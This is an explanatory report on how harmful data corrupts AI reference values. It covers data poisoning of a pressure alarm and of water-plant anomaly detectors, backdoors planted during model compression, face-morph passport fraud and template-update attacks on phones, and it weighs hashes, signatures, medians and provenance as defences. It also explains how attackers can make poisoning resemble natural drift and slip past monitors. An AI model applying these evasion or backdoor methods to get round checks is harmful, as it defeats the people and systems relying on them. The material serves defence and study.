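# Where harmful data enters an AI system: tampering while reference values are set, stored and used

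## When an AI system's reference values are set, stored and used

An AI system judges each new input against reference values, meaning anything it already holds for that purpose. A phone compares the face in front of its camera with a scan its owner enrolled, a spam filter compares an email with word patterns it learned from earlier emails, and an industrial alarm compares a pressure reading with a limit. If a reference value is wrong, the system can run exactly as designed and still give wrong answers, and it will keep giving them until somebody corrects the value.

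The simplest reference value is a threshold, a single number that separates one decision from another. An alarm with a threshold of 60 sounds at 61 and stays silent at 59. Far larger are the weights of a neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that turn its input into its output. No engineer types weights in. They come from training: a program feeds the network example after example, measures how far each output falls from the right one, and shifts the weights slightly so that the error shrinks. The weights therefore depend on the examples. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, draws the consequence that an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the system's logic. The result is hard to spot afterwards. An engineer can look at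 an alarm limit of 70 and ask why it is so high, but a model's weights make no sense to the human eye, as the OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* points out. (The Exchange is an open guide to AI security, with more than 170 contributing authors.)

An attacker can strike while a reference value is being set, stored or used. A value is set when a person enters it or a program learns it from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack at this stage in which the attacker sends spam full of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter that trains on it starts to block legitimate mail. The value is then stored in a file, database or memory chip. An intruder might break into the database that supplies a company chatbot's facts and rewrite an entry, a kind of attack covered in the OWASP AI Exchange's *4. Runtime conventional security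 threats*. The value is used during functional operation, when the system receives inputs and gives outputs. An attacker at this stage can leave the value unchanged and alter the input instead. A mask, for example, changes the camera image but not the photograph on file. *Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, including people who wore masks or used pictures of somebody else.

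### One pressure alarm, attacked in three ways

An engineer fits a pressure alarm to a tank. To find out what normal looks like, the engineer takes ten readings while the tank runs properly, and every one of them is 50. The alarm limit is the mean of the readings plus a margin of 10:

limit = (10 × 50) / 10 + 10 = 60

A reading of 68 is dangerous. With nobody interfering, 68 is above 60 and the alarm sounds.

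Suppose first that the attacker gets at the readings during setting and replaces two of the ten with 100. The arithmetic is still correct, but it now runs on false data:

limit = (8 × 50 + 2 × 100) / 10 + 10 = 70

Every later reading of 68 passes without an alarm. One planted reading of 140 would have been enough, since it gives a mean of 59 and a limit of 69, but one of 100 would not, since it gives a mean of 55 and a limit of 65. An attacker can shift a mean as far as they like with a single value if nobody questions it.

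Now suppose that all ten readings are genuine and the program correctly computes a limit of 60. Weeks later, somebody with write access to the configuration file that holds the limit changes it to 70. The alarm then behaves just as it did after the planted readings, and an operator who looks only at the limit cannot tell which of the two attacks happened.

An attacker with access to the sensor can silence the alarm without changing the readings used to set the limit or the file that stores it. If the limit is correctly set at 60 and the pressure reaches 68, the attacker can make the sensor report 58, and the alarm stays silent. Each false reading suppresses only one alarm. The limit is still correct, so the next accurate reading of 68 sets off the alarm. To keep it silent, the attacker has to falsify every dangerous reading.

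### Why one defence does not stop all three

The table sets four ordinary checks against the three attacks.

| Check | Two planted readings (setting) | Overwritten limit (storage) | False sensor report (operation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the limit from the logged readings | Misses it: the log also gives 70 | Exposes it: the log gives 60, the file holds 70 | Misses it: both give 60 |
| Compare the limit with a hash from just after setting | Misses it, and certifies the 70 | Exposes it | Misses it |
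| Use the median in place of the mean | Defeats it: the limit stays at 60 | No effect | No effect |
| Compare the live sensor with a second one | No help once the limit is 70 | No help | Exposes it |

Recomputing the limit from the log detects the overwritten limit because the attacker changed the file but not the log. It does not detect the planted readings because the two 100s are in the log and are included in the recomputation. It would also miss an intruder who overwrote the limit and then edited two logged readings to match, so the log needs its own protection.

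The same check exists for language models and has the same gap. Engineers often compress a model's weights so that it runs on smaller machines, and whoever compresses the model is usually not the party that trained it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) analyses a scheme in which the compressing party signs a list of the inputs it used, so that anybody can repeat the compression and compare the results. One of those inputs is a file that steers the compression, and the list identifies that file but cannot show that it is harmless.

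A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data changes. The engineer computes the configuration file's hash, records it, and computes it again later. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed. The method is fast even for large files. Dhekne (2026) measured a median of about 3.3 seconds for a one-gibibyte file in *Modelstamp*, a tool that checks a saved model before a program loads it.

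A hash can reveal only changes made after it was taken. If the engineer takes it while the limit is 60, the next check will detect a change to 70. But if the planted readings have already pushed the limit to 70, the hash will match that value and every later check will pass. Dhekne acknowledges that a model that is already malicious when its owner first saves it can pass all later checks. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that engineers lack efficient ways to cryptographically link a finished model to its training data, so a check on the model alone may miss poisoned data.

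An intruder who can overwrite both the limit and the recorded hash can make them match, so the hash check will miss the change. A digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows who approved a piece of data and that the data has not changed since, can reveal it. The signer produces the signature with a secret key and anyone can check it with the matching public key, so an intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered limit. But a signature does not show that the signer's judgement was sound. An engineer deceived by the planted readings will sign the 70 in good faith. A dishonest party that compresses a model can also plant a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, the trigger) and then sign the result "just as validly", in the words of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Attestation, a machine's signed report of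 the software it runs, likewise depends on the expected values that a verifier compares it with.

Provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it, could have exposed the planted readings in some cases. The NSA recommends keeping this record in a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. If the two 100s came from a maintenance laptop and the other eight readings from the sensor, the ledger would show it. If the attacker had tampered with the sensor itself during those two readings, the ledger would correctly list the sensor as their source and would not reveal the tampering. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, notes that provenance does not prevent an attack but helps afterwards, by making suspicious behaviour traceable and letting engineers quarantine the bad items or roll back to an earlier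 version.

A record of a model's training also becomes very large. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against backdoors, says the record might have to include the weights before and after every training step, along with that step's batch of data, settings and random seeds. The report concludes that a scalable method still needs research.

### What the median can and cannot do

Provenance, hashes and signatures all concern a value's history. The planted readings need a defence that limits the effect of false data, whatever its history. One such defence is to use the median, which is the middle value of a sorted list, or the average of the middle two. When sorted, the corrupted readings are eight 50s followed by two 100s. The fifth and sixth values are both 50, so the median is 50 and the limit stays at 60. The result would be the same if the two planted readings were 10,000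 each. With four planted readings the median is still 50, but with five it rises to 75 and the limit rises to 85, so the defence fails.

A related measure, the median absolute deviation, can pick out the planted readings one by one. Real readings vary a little, so suppose the honest ones are 48, 49, 49, 50, 50, 50, 51 and 51, again with two planted 100s. The median is 50, and the median absolute deviation, which is the middle value of the distances from that median, is 1. *XFED* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that many parties train together, gives the usual test. The test divides a reading's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, and treats the reading as an outlier if the result exceeds 3.5. The planted readings score 50 / 1.4826, or about 34, well above the threshold.

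The more familiar mean and standard deviation do much worse on the same ten numbers. The mean is 59.8, and the planted readings inflate the standard deviation to about 20. Each planted reading therefore lies only two standard deviations from the mean and would pass a test that rejects anything beyond three.

Reference values can also be corrupted without an attacker. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), a thesis on finding faults in large software services, considers what happens when a monitoring tool detects a fault late and includes abnormal readings in the period it treats as normal. These readings shift the mean and standard deviation more than the median, so baselines built on the median stay close to the true ones.

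The defence has three limits.

Genuine readings can be extreme. If the tank really reaches 100 for a few minutes at every start-up, two readings of 100 in ten are accurate, and a limit based on the median will raise an alarm each time. *Towards Safe World Models* gives examples from driving data, where emergency stops and half-hidden pedestrians are statistically unusual but are also what a safe system most needs to learn from. A filter that deletes every outlier would delete these examples as well.

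Calculating a reliable reference value also gets harder as the number of measured quantities grows. A pressure reading is a single number, but a photograph is thousands, and small deviations in each add up, so even a genuine example lies far from the centre. An attacker can place false examples at the same distance, all in one direction, without any of them standing out. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, an attacker who controls a share ε of the data can move the mean this way by an amount of order ε√d, where d is the number of quantities. For a fifth of the data and 10,000 quantities, that is on the order of 20 times the normal spread in any one direction. A version of the median for such data is a point that is central from every direction, but checking every direction takes too long, so practical methods search for suspicious directions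 instead.

The last limitation is the most awkward in practice, because reference values are seldom set only once. Vassilev and colleagues note that operators often retrain industrial attack detectors on data from the running plant, because normal values change as equipment ages, and that an attacker can use the retraining to make later attacks pass. Suppose the alarm recomputes its limit every month from the latest ten readings. An attacker who controls only the sensor makes it report 59 ten times, without touching the set-up procedure or the configuration file. No alarm sounds, because each report is below 60. At the end of the month the mean and median are both 59, so the new limit is 69 by either method, and a true reading of 68 no longer triggers the alarm.

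The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be natural drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This helps against a careless attacker, but one who knows the rule can make an attack look like drift by raising the false readings slowly, for example by one unit a month.

Checks on the limit can't catch the single false report of 58, because the limit is correct and its recomputed value, hash and signature are all valid. Catching the false report requires checking the live sensor, for instance against a second gauge on the same tank or against the readings just before and after. If the pressure climbs steadily through 55, 61 and 65 and then reads 58 for an instant, that last reading is suspect. *Towards Safe World Models* treats the safety of observations as a property of the whole sequence for a similar reason.

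### How official taxonomies divide the subject

Two widely used schemes sort attacks on AI systems by when they happen. The first is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as AI 100-2. For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish a training stage from a deployment stage. Attacks during training are types of poisoning, in which the attacker may control some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the program code. During deployment, the attacker alters the finished model's inputs to change its answers (evasion) or queries it to extract private information.

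The second scheme, in the OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview*, separates threats during development, threats that come through the model's input, and other threats to the running system. The Exchange's *2. Input threats* places evasion in the input group, along with prompt injection, which is text placed in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

The division into setting, storage and functional operation is this report's own arrangement and belongs to neither scheme. It maps onto them as follows.

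| Stage | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Training stage: data poisoning | Development time: data poisoning, including false entries made in operation that feed into training |
| Storage | No stage of its own: control of a model's parameters counts as model poisoning in the training stage, and attacks on the surrounding computer platform fall to ordinary cybersecurity | Two groups: tampering with parameters during development, and tampering with parameters or stored context data in the running system |
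| Functional operation | Deployment stage: evasion | Input threats: evasion and prompt injection |

The three arrangements differ most in how they treat storage. Overwriting an alarm's limit is the same act whether it happens the day before the alarm goes live or the day after, and a hash exposes it in both cases. The OWASP scheme puts the two cases in different groups, which helps a company decide which team should guard the file but is less useful for working out which check would have caught the change. The NIST stages describe learning, so they have no obvious place for a photograph that a clerk enrols in a database without any training.

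Backdoors span two of the three stages, because the attacker plants the behaviour in one and presents the trigger in another. Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

Other guides divide the lifecycle into more stages. The NSA uses six stages from an earlier NIST framework, and *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, uses four: design, develop, deploy and operate. RAND's table of safeguards lists provenance and model integrity in all four, but the guide warns that a single integrity check is not enough, because engineers must apply the same safeguards differently at each stage. Legitimate changes also need care. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that a new threshold can invalidate earlier test results, and advises engineers to retest after every such change.

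### Why "poisoning" is too broad a word

Poisoning means corrupting data that a system learns from or later relies on, so that its reference values become wrong. Security writers define its scope differently. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for attacks at the training stage. The OWASP AI Exchange also uses it when an intruder changes a model's parameters in a live system. It describes tampering with stored context data as "very similar to data poisoning", and includes in such data an assistant's agent memory (notes that it writes for itself and reads in later sessions).

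In the wider usage, "poisoning" covers both the planted readings and the overwritten limit. A hash of the limit taken after it is set can reveal the overwriting but not the planted readings, because the limit they distorted still matches the hash. Someone told only that an attacker poisoned the alarm therefore can't know whether the hash would help.

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, likewise call the term insufficient for language models because the object attacked varies. It can be the text a model first learns from, the examples that later shape its behaviour, the documents it looks up, its tool descriptions, its memory, the tests used to evaluate it, or the logs used to monitor it. Their June 2026 survey follows a system through eight stages and lists different defences for each. For data collection, they recommend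 tracking provenance, removing duplicates and scanning for poisoned items. For packaging a finished model, they recommend signatures and reproducible builds. For the documents and memories a model consults, they recommend lists of approved sources and keeping users' memories separate.

These defences cannot replace one another. Checking the signature on a model file, for example, will not detect a false document that an outsider later adds to the model's library. An engineer who reads "two false readings in the set-up log" or "a changed limit in the configuration file" in an incident report knows where to look and which check to run, which would not be clear from the word "poisoning" alone.

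## A blended photograph on a passport application

A passport photograph is a reference value that border officers and automated gates may use for ten years, and in many countries the applicant supplies it. An applicant can submit a morph, a portrait blended from two people's faces. The applicant doesn't have to break into any system, because the passport office itself accepts the picture, prints it and writes it to the passport's chip.

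Usually, an accomplice with a clean record applies for the passport, and someone whom the authorities would refuse or arrest then travels on it. Ngan and Grother (2025) call such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance for agencies that handle identity photographs. They trace the academic literature to a 2014 paper, *The Magic Passport*, and note that people without much technical skill can make a morph with phone apps, desktop programs or generative AI tools.

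### From a photograph to a match

An automated border gate takes a live photograph of the traveller and reads the enrolled photograph from the passport's chip. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features. The gate computes a similarity score from the two lists and opens if the score is above a threshold.

Training adjusts the network so that two photographs of one person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. ArcFace, the network that Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Arc2Morph*, use to describe faces, produces 512 numbers for each. A common similarity score treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

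similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of arrow a. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

The operator chooses the threshold by deciding how many false matches to tolerate. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing test of software against morphs, uses a threshold at which one in 10,000 comparisons between different people produces a false match. A stricter threshold lets fewer impostors through but turns away more honest travellers, because faces age over the life of a passport.

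### Why one photograph matches two people

Suppose a face has only two features, the applicant's are (1, 0), the other traveller's are (0, 1), and the threshold for a match is 0.35. These numbers are invented, but real systems use the same geometry. The two people score 0 against each other, so neither could use the other's passport.

*Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) explains that a morph's features lie roughly between those of its two contributors. An even blend is therefore near (0.5, 0.5). It scores 0.71 against both the applicant and the other traveller, so the gate opens for both. Real scores would be lower because live photographs never reproduce a face exactly, but 0.71 is well above the threshold.

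An uneven blend can also work. With 70% of the applicant and 30% of the other traveller, the features are (0.7, 0.3), and the scores are 0.92 and 0.39. Both still pass, and the picture now looks much more like the applicant at the passport counter. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that Uwe Seidel of Germany's federal criminal police told a workshop in October 2025 that 30% of another person's facial features can be enough for a match.

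Real systems are about as easy to fool as the example suggests. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) tested morphs on four modern face recognition systems, each set to a false match rate of one in a thousand. Between 71% and 99% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the system and the blending method.

A threshold of 0.75 would stop the even blend in the example, but it would also stop honest travellers whose scores have dropped below 0.75 through ageing, injury or a poor camera. Better recognition software has not removed this trade-off. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that Mei Ngan of NIST showed results for five leading developers in May 2026. Over seven years, their algorithms had become much better at recognising ordinary photographs, but their resistance to morphs had improved little, if at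 all. One likely reason is that developers train these systems to overlook differences between two pictures of the same face, and a morph resembles another picture of that face. Ngan hopes that work on telling twins apart will eventually help.

Human officers have similar trouble. Ngan and Grother write that an alert officer would probably notice a blend of a man and a woman, but that a blend of two people of the same sex and of similar age and race is considerably harder to spot. To an officer who knows neither person, such a blend looks like any other stranger.

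### What the signature on the chip protects

When a state issues a passport, it signs a list of hashes of the photograph and the other data on the chip. The reader at the border checks the hashes and the signature, so it detects a replaced photograph even if a thief has rewritten the list to match. This protects the stored photograph well for as long as the passport is valid.

The state signed the file with the morph already in it, so the morph passes both checks, as the pressure alarm's false limit of 70 does. The state certified the photograph without checking that it shows one person.

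Germany requires another signature earlier in the process. The *Verordnung zur Entlastung der Bundespolizei und der Verwaltung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2026), an Interior Ministry ordinance that recasts the passport rules, requires the local passport office to sign and encrypt the application data before sending them to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must reject data with an invalid signature. This prevents someone from swapping the photograph on its way to the manufacturer, but an applicant can still submit a blended one.

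### Detecting a blend with one photograph or two

A single-image detector uses only the submitted photograph. It checks for traces of blending, such as faint double edges around the iris or nostrils, or abrupt changes in skin texture. A passport office can run it as soon as an application arrives.

A differential detector compares the passport photograph with one of the person taken under trusted conditions, such as by the camera at a border gate. In the example above, the second traveller's live photograph scores 0.71 against the even blend, while two unaltered pictures of one person might score 0.9. That gap alone is weak evidence of blending, because ageing also lowers scores.

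Jin and colleagues look for a better sign of morphing by blending the passport photograph again, this time with the live photograph, and measuring how much closer the result is to the live face. For the even blend, the new picture is one quarter applicant and three quarters traveller, and its score against the traveller rises from 0.71 to 0.95. An unblended passport photograph already has a high score that can rise only a little, so a large rise suggests a morph. The method worked across several blending methods, but one of the two datasets has only 102 unblended pairs, so a single false alarm there changes the error rate by about one percentage point.

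NIST has found that single-image detectors work well on morphs from a program whose output they trained on, but their accuracy on unfamiliar methods is "often very poor", according to Ngan and Grother. Differential detectors perform more evenly across all the morphing methods tested, including some that NIST keeps secret from developers. They mostly build on face recognition, so they respond to a mismatch between identities and depend less on the traces a particular program leaves.

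This matters because attackers can choose their software and new programs keep appearing. Di Domenico and colleagues built a morphing tool on a generative model that draws realistic faces from identity features. Its morphs fooled recognition systems about as well as those from older methods, which line up points on two faces and blend the pixels. Researchers had long considered those older methods the hardest to beat.

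By May 2026, a leading differential detector caught about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, Biometric Update reported from Ngan's talk. Seven months earlier, attendees at a workshop heard that the best algorithms were approaching error rates of 2% for both missed morphs and false alarms, but that figure was for low-quality morphs.

A differential detector is of little use to a passport office that has only the photograph submitted with the application. When someone renews a passport, the office can compare the new photograph with the applicant's earlier ones, which helps if those were genuine.

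### What a printer and a scanner do to the evidence

Some passport offices still take a paper photograph and scan it. In an October 2026 study, Paulo and colleagues tested how printing and scanning affect single-image detectors. They printed 204 genuine portraits and 5,483 morphs made by six methods, using one laser printer and glossy photo paper. They then scanned every print on two office scanners, at 300 and at 600 dots per inch. They ran eight detectors, which had all been trained only on digital images, on the original files and on the scans.

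The study measures each detector by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of morphs it misses equals the share of genuine photographs it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Original files | Printed and rescanned at 600 dots per inch |
|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++, the least affected | 1.06% | 7.27% |
| FD-MAD, the most affected | 5.10% | 77.51% |
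| Average of all eight | 11.00% | 41.85% |

Scanning at 300 dots per inch gave almost the same average, 41.72%, and the second scanner gave 39% to 40%, so a sharper scan does not solve the problem. A printer forms the picture from dots of ink and a scanner samples it again, and both steps change the fine texture in which detectors find traces of blending. The broader shape of the face survives, and the four recognition systems still accepted between 81% and more than 99% of the printed and scanned attacks at the same strict threshold.

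An error rate above 50% is odd, because a detector with no evidence left could still guess and be right about half the time. FD-MAD, developed by the same three researchers, had a 100% error rate on morphs from three of the six methods. At that rate, every morph scores as more genuine than every real photograph. The evidence was still there after printing, but reversed, so a detector trained on printed pictures might well recover much of its accuracy. The study deliberately included no such retraining, and a different printer or paper might produce different figures.

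The type of error also matters to a passport office. In an earlier NIST test on printed photographs, most errors were false alarms, which take up staff time, whereas FD-MAD missed morphs. Paulo and colleagues conclude that an office cannot assume its detector will err towards false alarms and has to test it on printed pictures.

### Seven morphs and a thousand honest applicants

A detector's usefulness depends on how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother describe this as unknown and hard to measure without detection tools. The known cases were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work. In a survey at a NIST conference, 10 of 112 respondents reported more than 200 incidents each in 2024 and another six reported at least 50, according to Biometric Update. Conference attendees are not a random sample, and some may have counted the same cases.

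Any calculation therefore has to invent the prevalence. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 applications contain a morph, and that the office has a trusted photograph of every applicant, so that it can use the differential detector with the 72% catch rate:

morphs caught = 0.72 × 10 ≈ 7

honest applicants flagged = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

The detector misses three morphs, and only about one flagged photograph in 140 is a morph. The result changes a great deal with the invented number:

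| Morphs per 100,000 applications | Morphs caught | Honest applicants flagged | Share of flags that are morphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 72 | 999 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 720 | 990 | 42% |

Germany issues around 14 million identity documents a year, according to *Deployment of live enrollment of facial images in Germany* (2025), slides that the German Interior Ministry presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets passport standards. With a false alarm rate of one in a hundred, a country issuing that many documents would flag about 140,000 honest applicants a year.

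An office can raise the detector's threshold until its staff can check every flagged photograph, as Ngan and Grother suggest for places where morphs are probably rare, but the detector will then miss more morphs. NIST ranks detectors at a stricter setting of three false alarms in a thousand, which would still flag 300 of every 100,000 honest applicants. Ngan has suggested running detectors "behind the scenes" at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards, so that false alarms do not delay anyone at a counter or gate. This would also begin to show how common morphs are.

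Staff then have to settle each case by other means. They can look for traces of blending, compare scars, moles and ears with another photograph, and check the image file's metadata, which may still contain the name of a morphing program if the attacker was careless. They can also search the office's database of past applicants. A genuine renewal should match the applicant's own earlier photographs with very high scores, while a morph tends to match one or both of the people blended into it with high but noticeably lower scores. If doubt remains, the office can ask the applicant to come in for a new photograph.

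### Taking the photograph under trusted conditions

An office that photographs every applicant itself doesn't have to detect morphs in submitted pictures. Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out of the system one of the most effective defences, and they prefer live capture in front of a trained attendant. They place less trust in unattended photo booths, which must block file uploads and also detect attacks such as holding a tablet displaying a morph up to the lens.

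Norway, Sweden and Hungary were already using live capture by 2023, according to *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2023). EU law on identity cards said only that member states "could consider" it.

Germany stopped accepting paper photographs for ordinary domestic applications on 1 May 2025. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) says the underlying law aims in particular to prevent face morphing. Applicants can have their picture taken at the passport office or by a commercial photographer, who sends it electronically. The Interior Ministry acknowledges in its slides for ICAO that allowing commercial photographers was a compromise made after their associations intervened.

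The machine that takes the picture at the office must be certified. The state-owned system, PointID, records a one-second video, picks the best frame, and checks for masks, screens and similar tricks. The picture goes straight to the authority, so an applicant has no chance to replace it with a file.

A photographer who uses the cloud route must register with a cloud service and prove their identity and trade. Before each upload, they confirm their identity again with an electronic ID. The software encrypts the picture so that the cloud service cannot read it. The photographer gives the customer a printed code, which the passport office uses to fetch the picture. The service permanently attaches the uploader's pseudonym to the picture. If specific facts suggest that somebody made a picture improperly, the office can demand the name behind the pseudonym. The Bundesministerium des Innern requires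 services to keep the transfer records for ten years and six months. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber of Germany's states, consented to the ordinance containing these rules on 30 January 2026.

These rules stop an applicant from bringing in a home-made morph and an outsider from changing a picture in transit, but they do not stop a dishonest photographer. The ordinance requires certification for capture machines connected to an authority's network and for the software that encrypts and sends pictures, but not for the ordinary camera in a photographer's studio. If the photographer blends two faces before uploading, the encrypted channel delivers the morph intact. The pseudonym may help investigators find the culprit, but only if someone first suspects the picture.

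The Federal Ministry of the Interior and for Community considered checking photographers for security concerns when they registered. It chose to rely on strict identification instead because it did not want to place them under "blanket suspicion", according to its draft of the rules, *Ordinance amending the Identity Card Ordinance, the Passport Ordinance, the Residence Ordinance* (2023).

This gap affects many documents. Biometric Update reported that roughly half of the pictures in August 2025 were taken at the office, and the rest came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud. Certification also lagged behind the law. *E-Passport Transfer to offer photo studios secure transfer of passport photos* (heise online, 2025) reported that no transfer service on the market had an official certificate in June 2025, a month after the rules took effect. One provider, pixolo, announced that it received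 its certificate on 18 December.

A German who applies at a consulate may also still hand in a printed photograph if the consulate's equipment cannot take a picture. The passport register then records the source of the photograph as "nicht verifizierbar" (not verifiable), but this record may not reach the border. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates might skip morph detection for passports from countries with secure live capture, to reduce false alarms. A gate that applied this rule to all German passports would also skip those with unverifiable photographs and those issued before May 2025, some of which remain valid until 2035.

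Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* also lists human error at the authorities and weaker standards in other countries among the remaining risks. The institute develops morph detectors, so it has an interest in concluding that they are still necessary, but its point about other countries is hard to dispute. German gates also admit travellers whose governments accept photographs from applicants, and a differential detector at those gates has the live picture it needs.

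### When the enrolled face keeps changing

A passport photograph stays the same until renewal. Some phones and other devices, however, use new pictures to update the enrolled template (the stored features of the owner's face) so that they still recognise the owner after a new hairstyle or a few years of ageing. Each update sets the reference again, so harmful data can enter then as well as at enrolment.

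Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, showed how an attacker can use this. The attacker needs a photograph of the owner and physical access to the device's camera, but cannot read or edit the stored template. In the earlier example, the owner is at (1, 0), the attacker is at (0, 1) and the threshold is 0.35. The attacker's bare face scores 0, so the device stays locked. Specially designed glasses can shift the features that the camera records. If a pair moves the attacker's face to (0.5, 0.87), it scores 0.5, and the device unlocks and adds the picture to the template. If the device accepts a match with any stored picture, the attacker can then unlock it without the glasses, because the bare face scores 0.87 against the new picture.

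A real attack usually takes several such steps. More than 70% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts when the attacker knew which recognition network the system used and how it updated, compared with about 15% when the attacker didn't know the network. The owner can still unlock the device, so they have little reason to enrol again.

The device itself changes the template through its normal update procedure, so keeping the template in a protected chip does not help. But the attacker's pictures push the template steadily in one direction, and Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector for this shift. It caught more than 99% of attacks after two planted pictures. Its equal error rate was between 7% and 14%, because natural changes, such as a growing beard, can also push the template in one direction. The same problem affects any baseline that a system keeps relearning from its own inputs.

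A device can instead require proof of identity that does not depend on the face. At the time of the study, Microsoft's Windows Hello required the owner's PIN or password before updating the template, so an attacker with the right glasses but no PIN or password could not add a picture.

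## Attack records mixed into a water plant's training data

Water plants, power stations and factories use anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when the plant departs from it. The reference value is the learned model of normal operation. Engineers build it from archived sensor readings that they assume contain no attacks. Nobody checks that each of the hundreds of thousands of rows of pump and valve readings was normal.

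Most such detectors learn from normal records alone, because a plant produces plenty of them and few examples of attacks. Any attack record left in the training data is therefore treated as an example of normal operation. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this data can be corrupted. Somebody may fail to label an attack, mark the wrong start and end times, or merge two data exports carelessly, which leaves attack records among the normal ones. Or an intruder may get into the historian, the server that archives a plant's readings, and alter normal records stored there. The first can happen without an intruder in the archive, because an attack that nobody noticed is already stored as normal operation.

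### A score and a threshold

An anomaly detector scores how unusual each new record is, then compares the score with a threshold. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. After training on normal records, it rebuilds similar records more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the rebuilding error serves as the score. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, note that many plant detectors raise an alarm only if every record in a short window, such as the last ten, scores above the threshold, which avoids alarms over a single odd reading.

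Engineers usually set the threshold after training, on a separate batch of records called the calibration set. Harmful data can enter there too. Suppose an engineer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 records. If 1,000 calibration records are all normal and score below 2, a threshold of 2 is enough. But if ten of them come from an unnoticed attack and score between 18 and 20, the engineer has to raise the threshold almost to 20 to get only one alarm from the set. Most attacks of that kind will then go undetected, even though every score is correct.

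### Eleven detectors and one small treatment plant

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues published a study of the effects of contaminated training records when the calibration set is clean. They used data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant's log records the state of each sensor, pump and valve once a second. Researchers recorded normal operation for seven days and then carried out 36 attacks over four days. In one attack, a falsified water-level reading falls by a millimetre a second, so the controller keeps filling a tank that is already full.

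The cleaned dataset had 449,919 records of 44 measurements each, and 12% of the records came from attacks. For ten of the detectors, the researchers split the records at random, using 70% for training, 15% for setting the threshold and 15% for the final test. The detectors learned only from the normal records in the training part. The eleventh detector works on sequences of 30 records, so the researchers gave it unbroken stretches of data instead.

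The researchers then contaminated the training data in three ways. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records and presents them as normal. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise slightly alters some of the existing normal records. With each method, the researchers added or altered a number of records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of normal training records. They ran every combination three times with different random choices.

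### What one attack record in a hundred did

The study measures each detector by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged records that are attacks, and recall is the share of attack records that the detector flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector can't score well by flagging nearly every record. Ozbek and colleagues tried and dropped a twelfth detector that did this. Its recall was 0.92 and its precision 0.11, which average 0.52 but give an F1 of 0.20. Flagging every record in the test would give an F1 of 0.22.

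With clean training data, the best detectors had F1 scores close to 0.88. A 1% random injection of attack records cut F1 from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.440 for LSTM-AE. The table gives the full names of all eleven detectors, how each one scores a record, and its largest fall in F1 across the twelve combinations of injection method and budget.

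| Detector | A record scores high if | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder (LSTM-AE) | the network rebuilds its 30-record sequence badly | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | its surroundings are emptier than those of its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) | its neighbours all lie in much the same direction | 0.874 | 0.674 |
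| Autoencoder (AE) | the network rebuilds it badly | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | the fifth-nearest training record is far away | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | it lies outside a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
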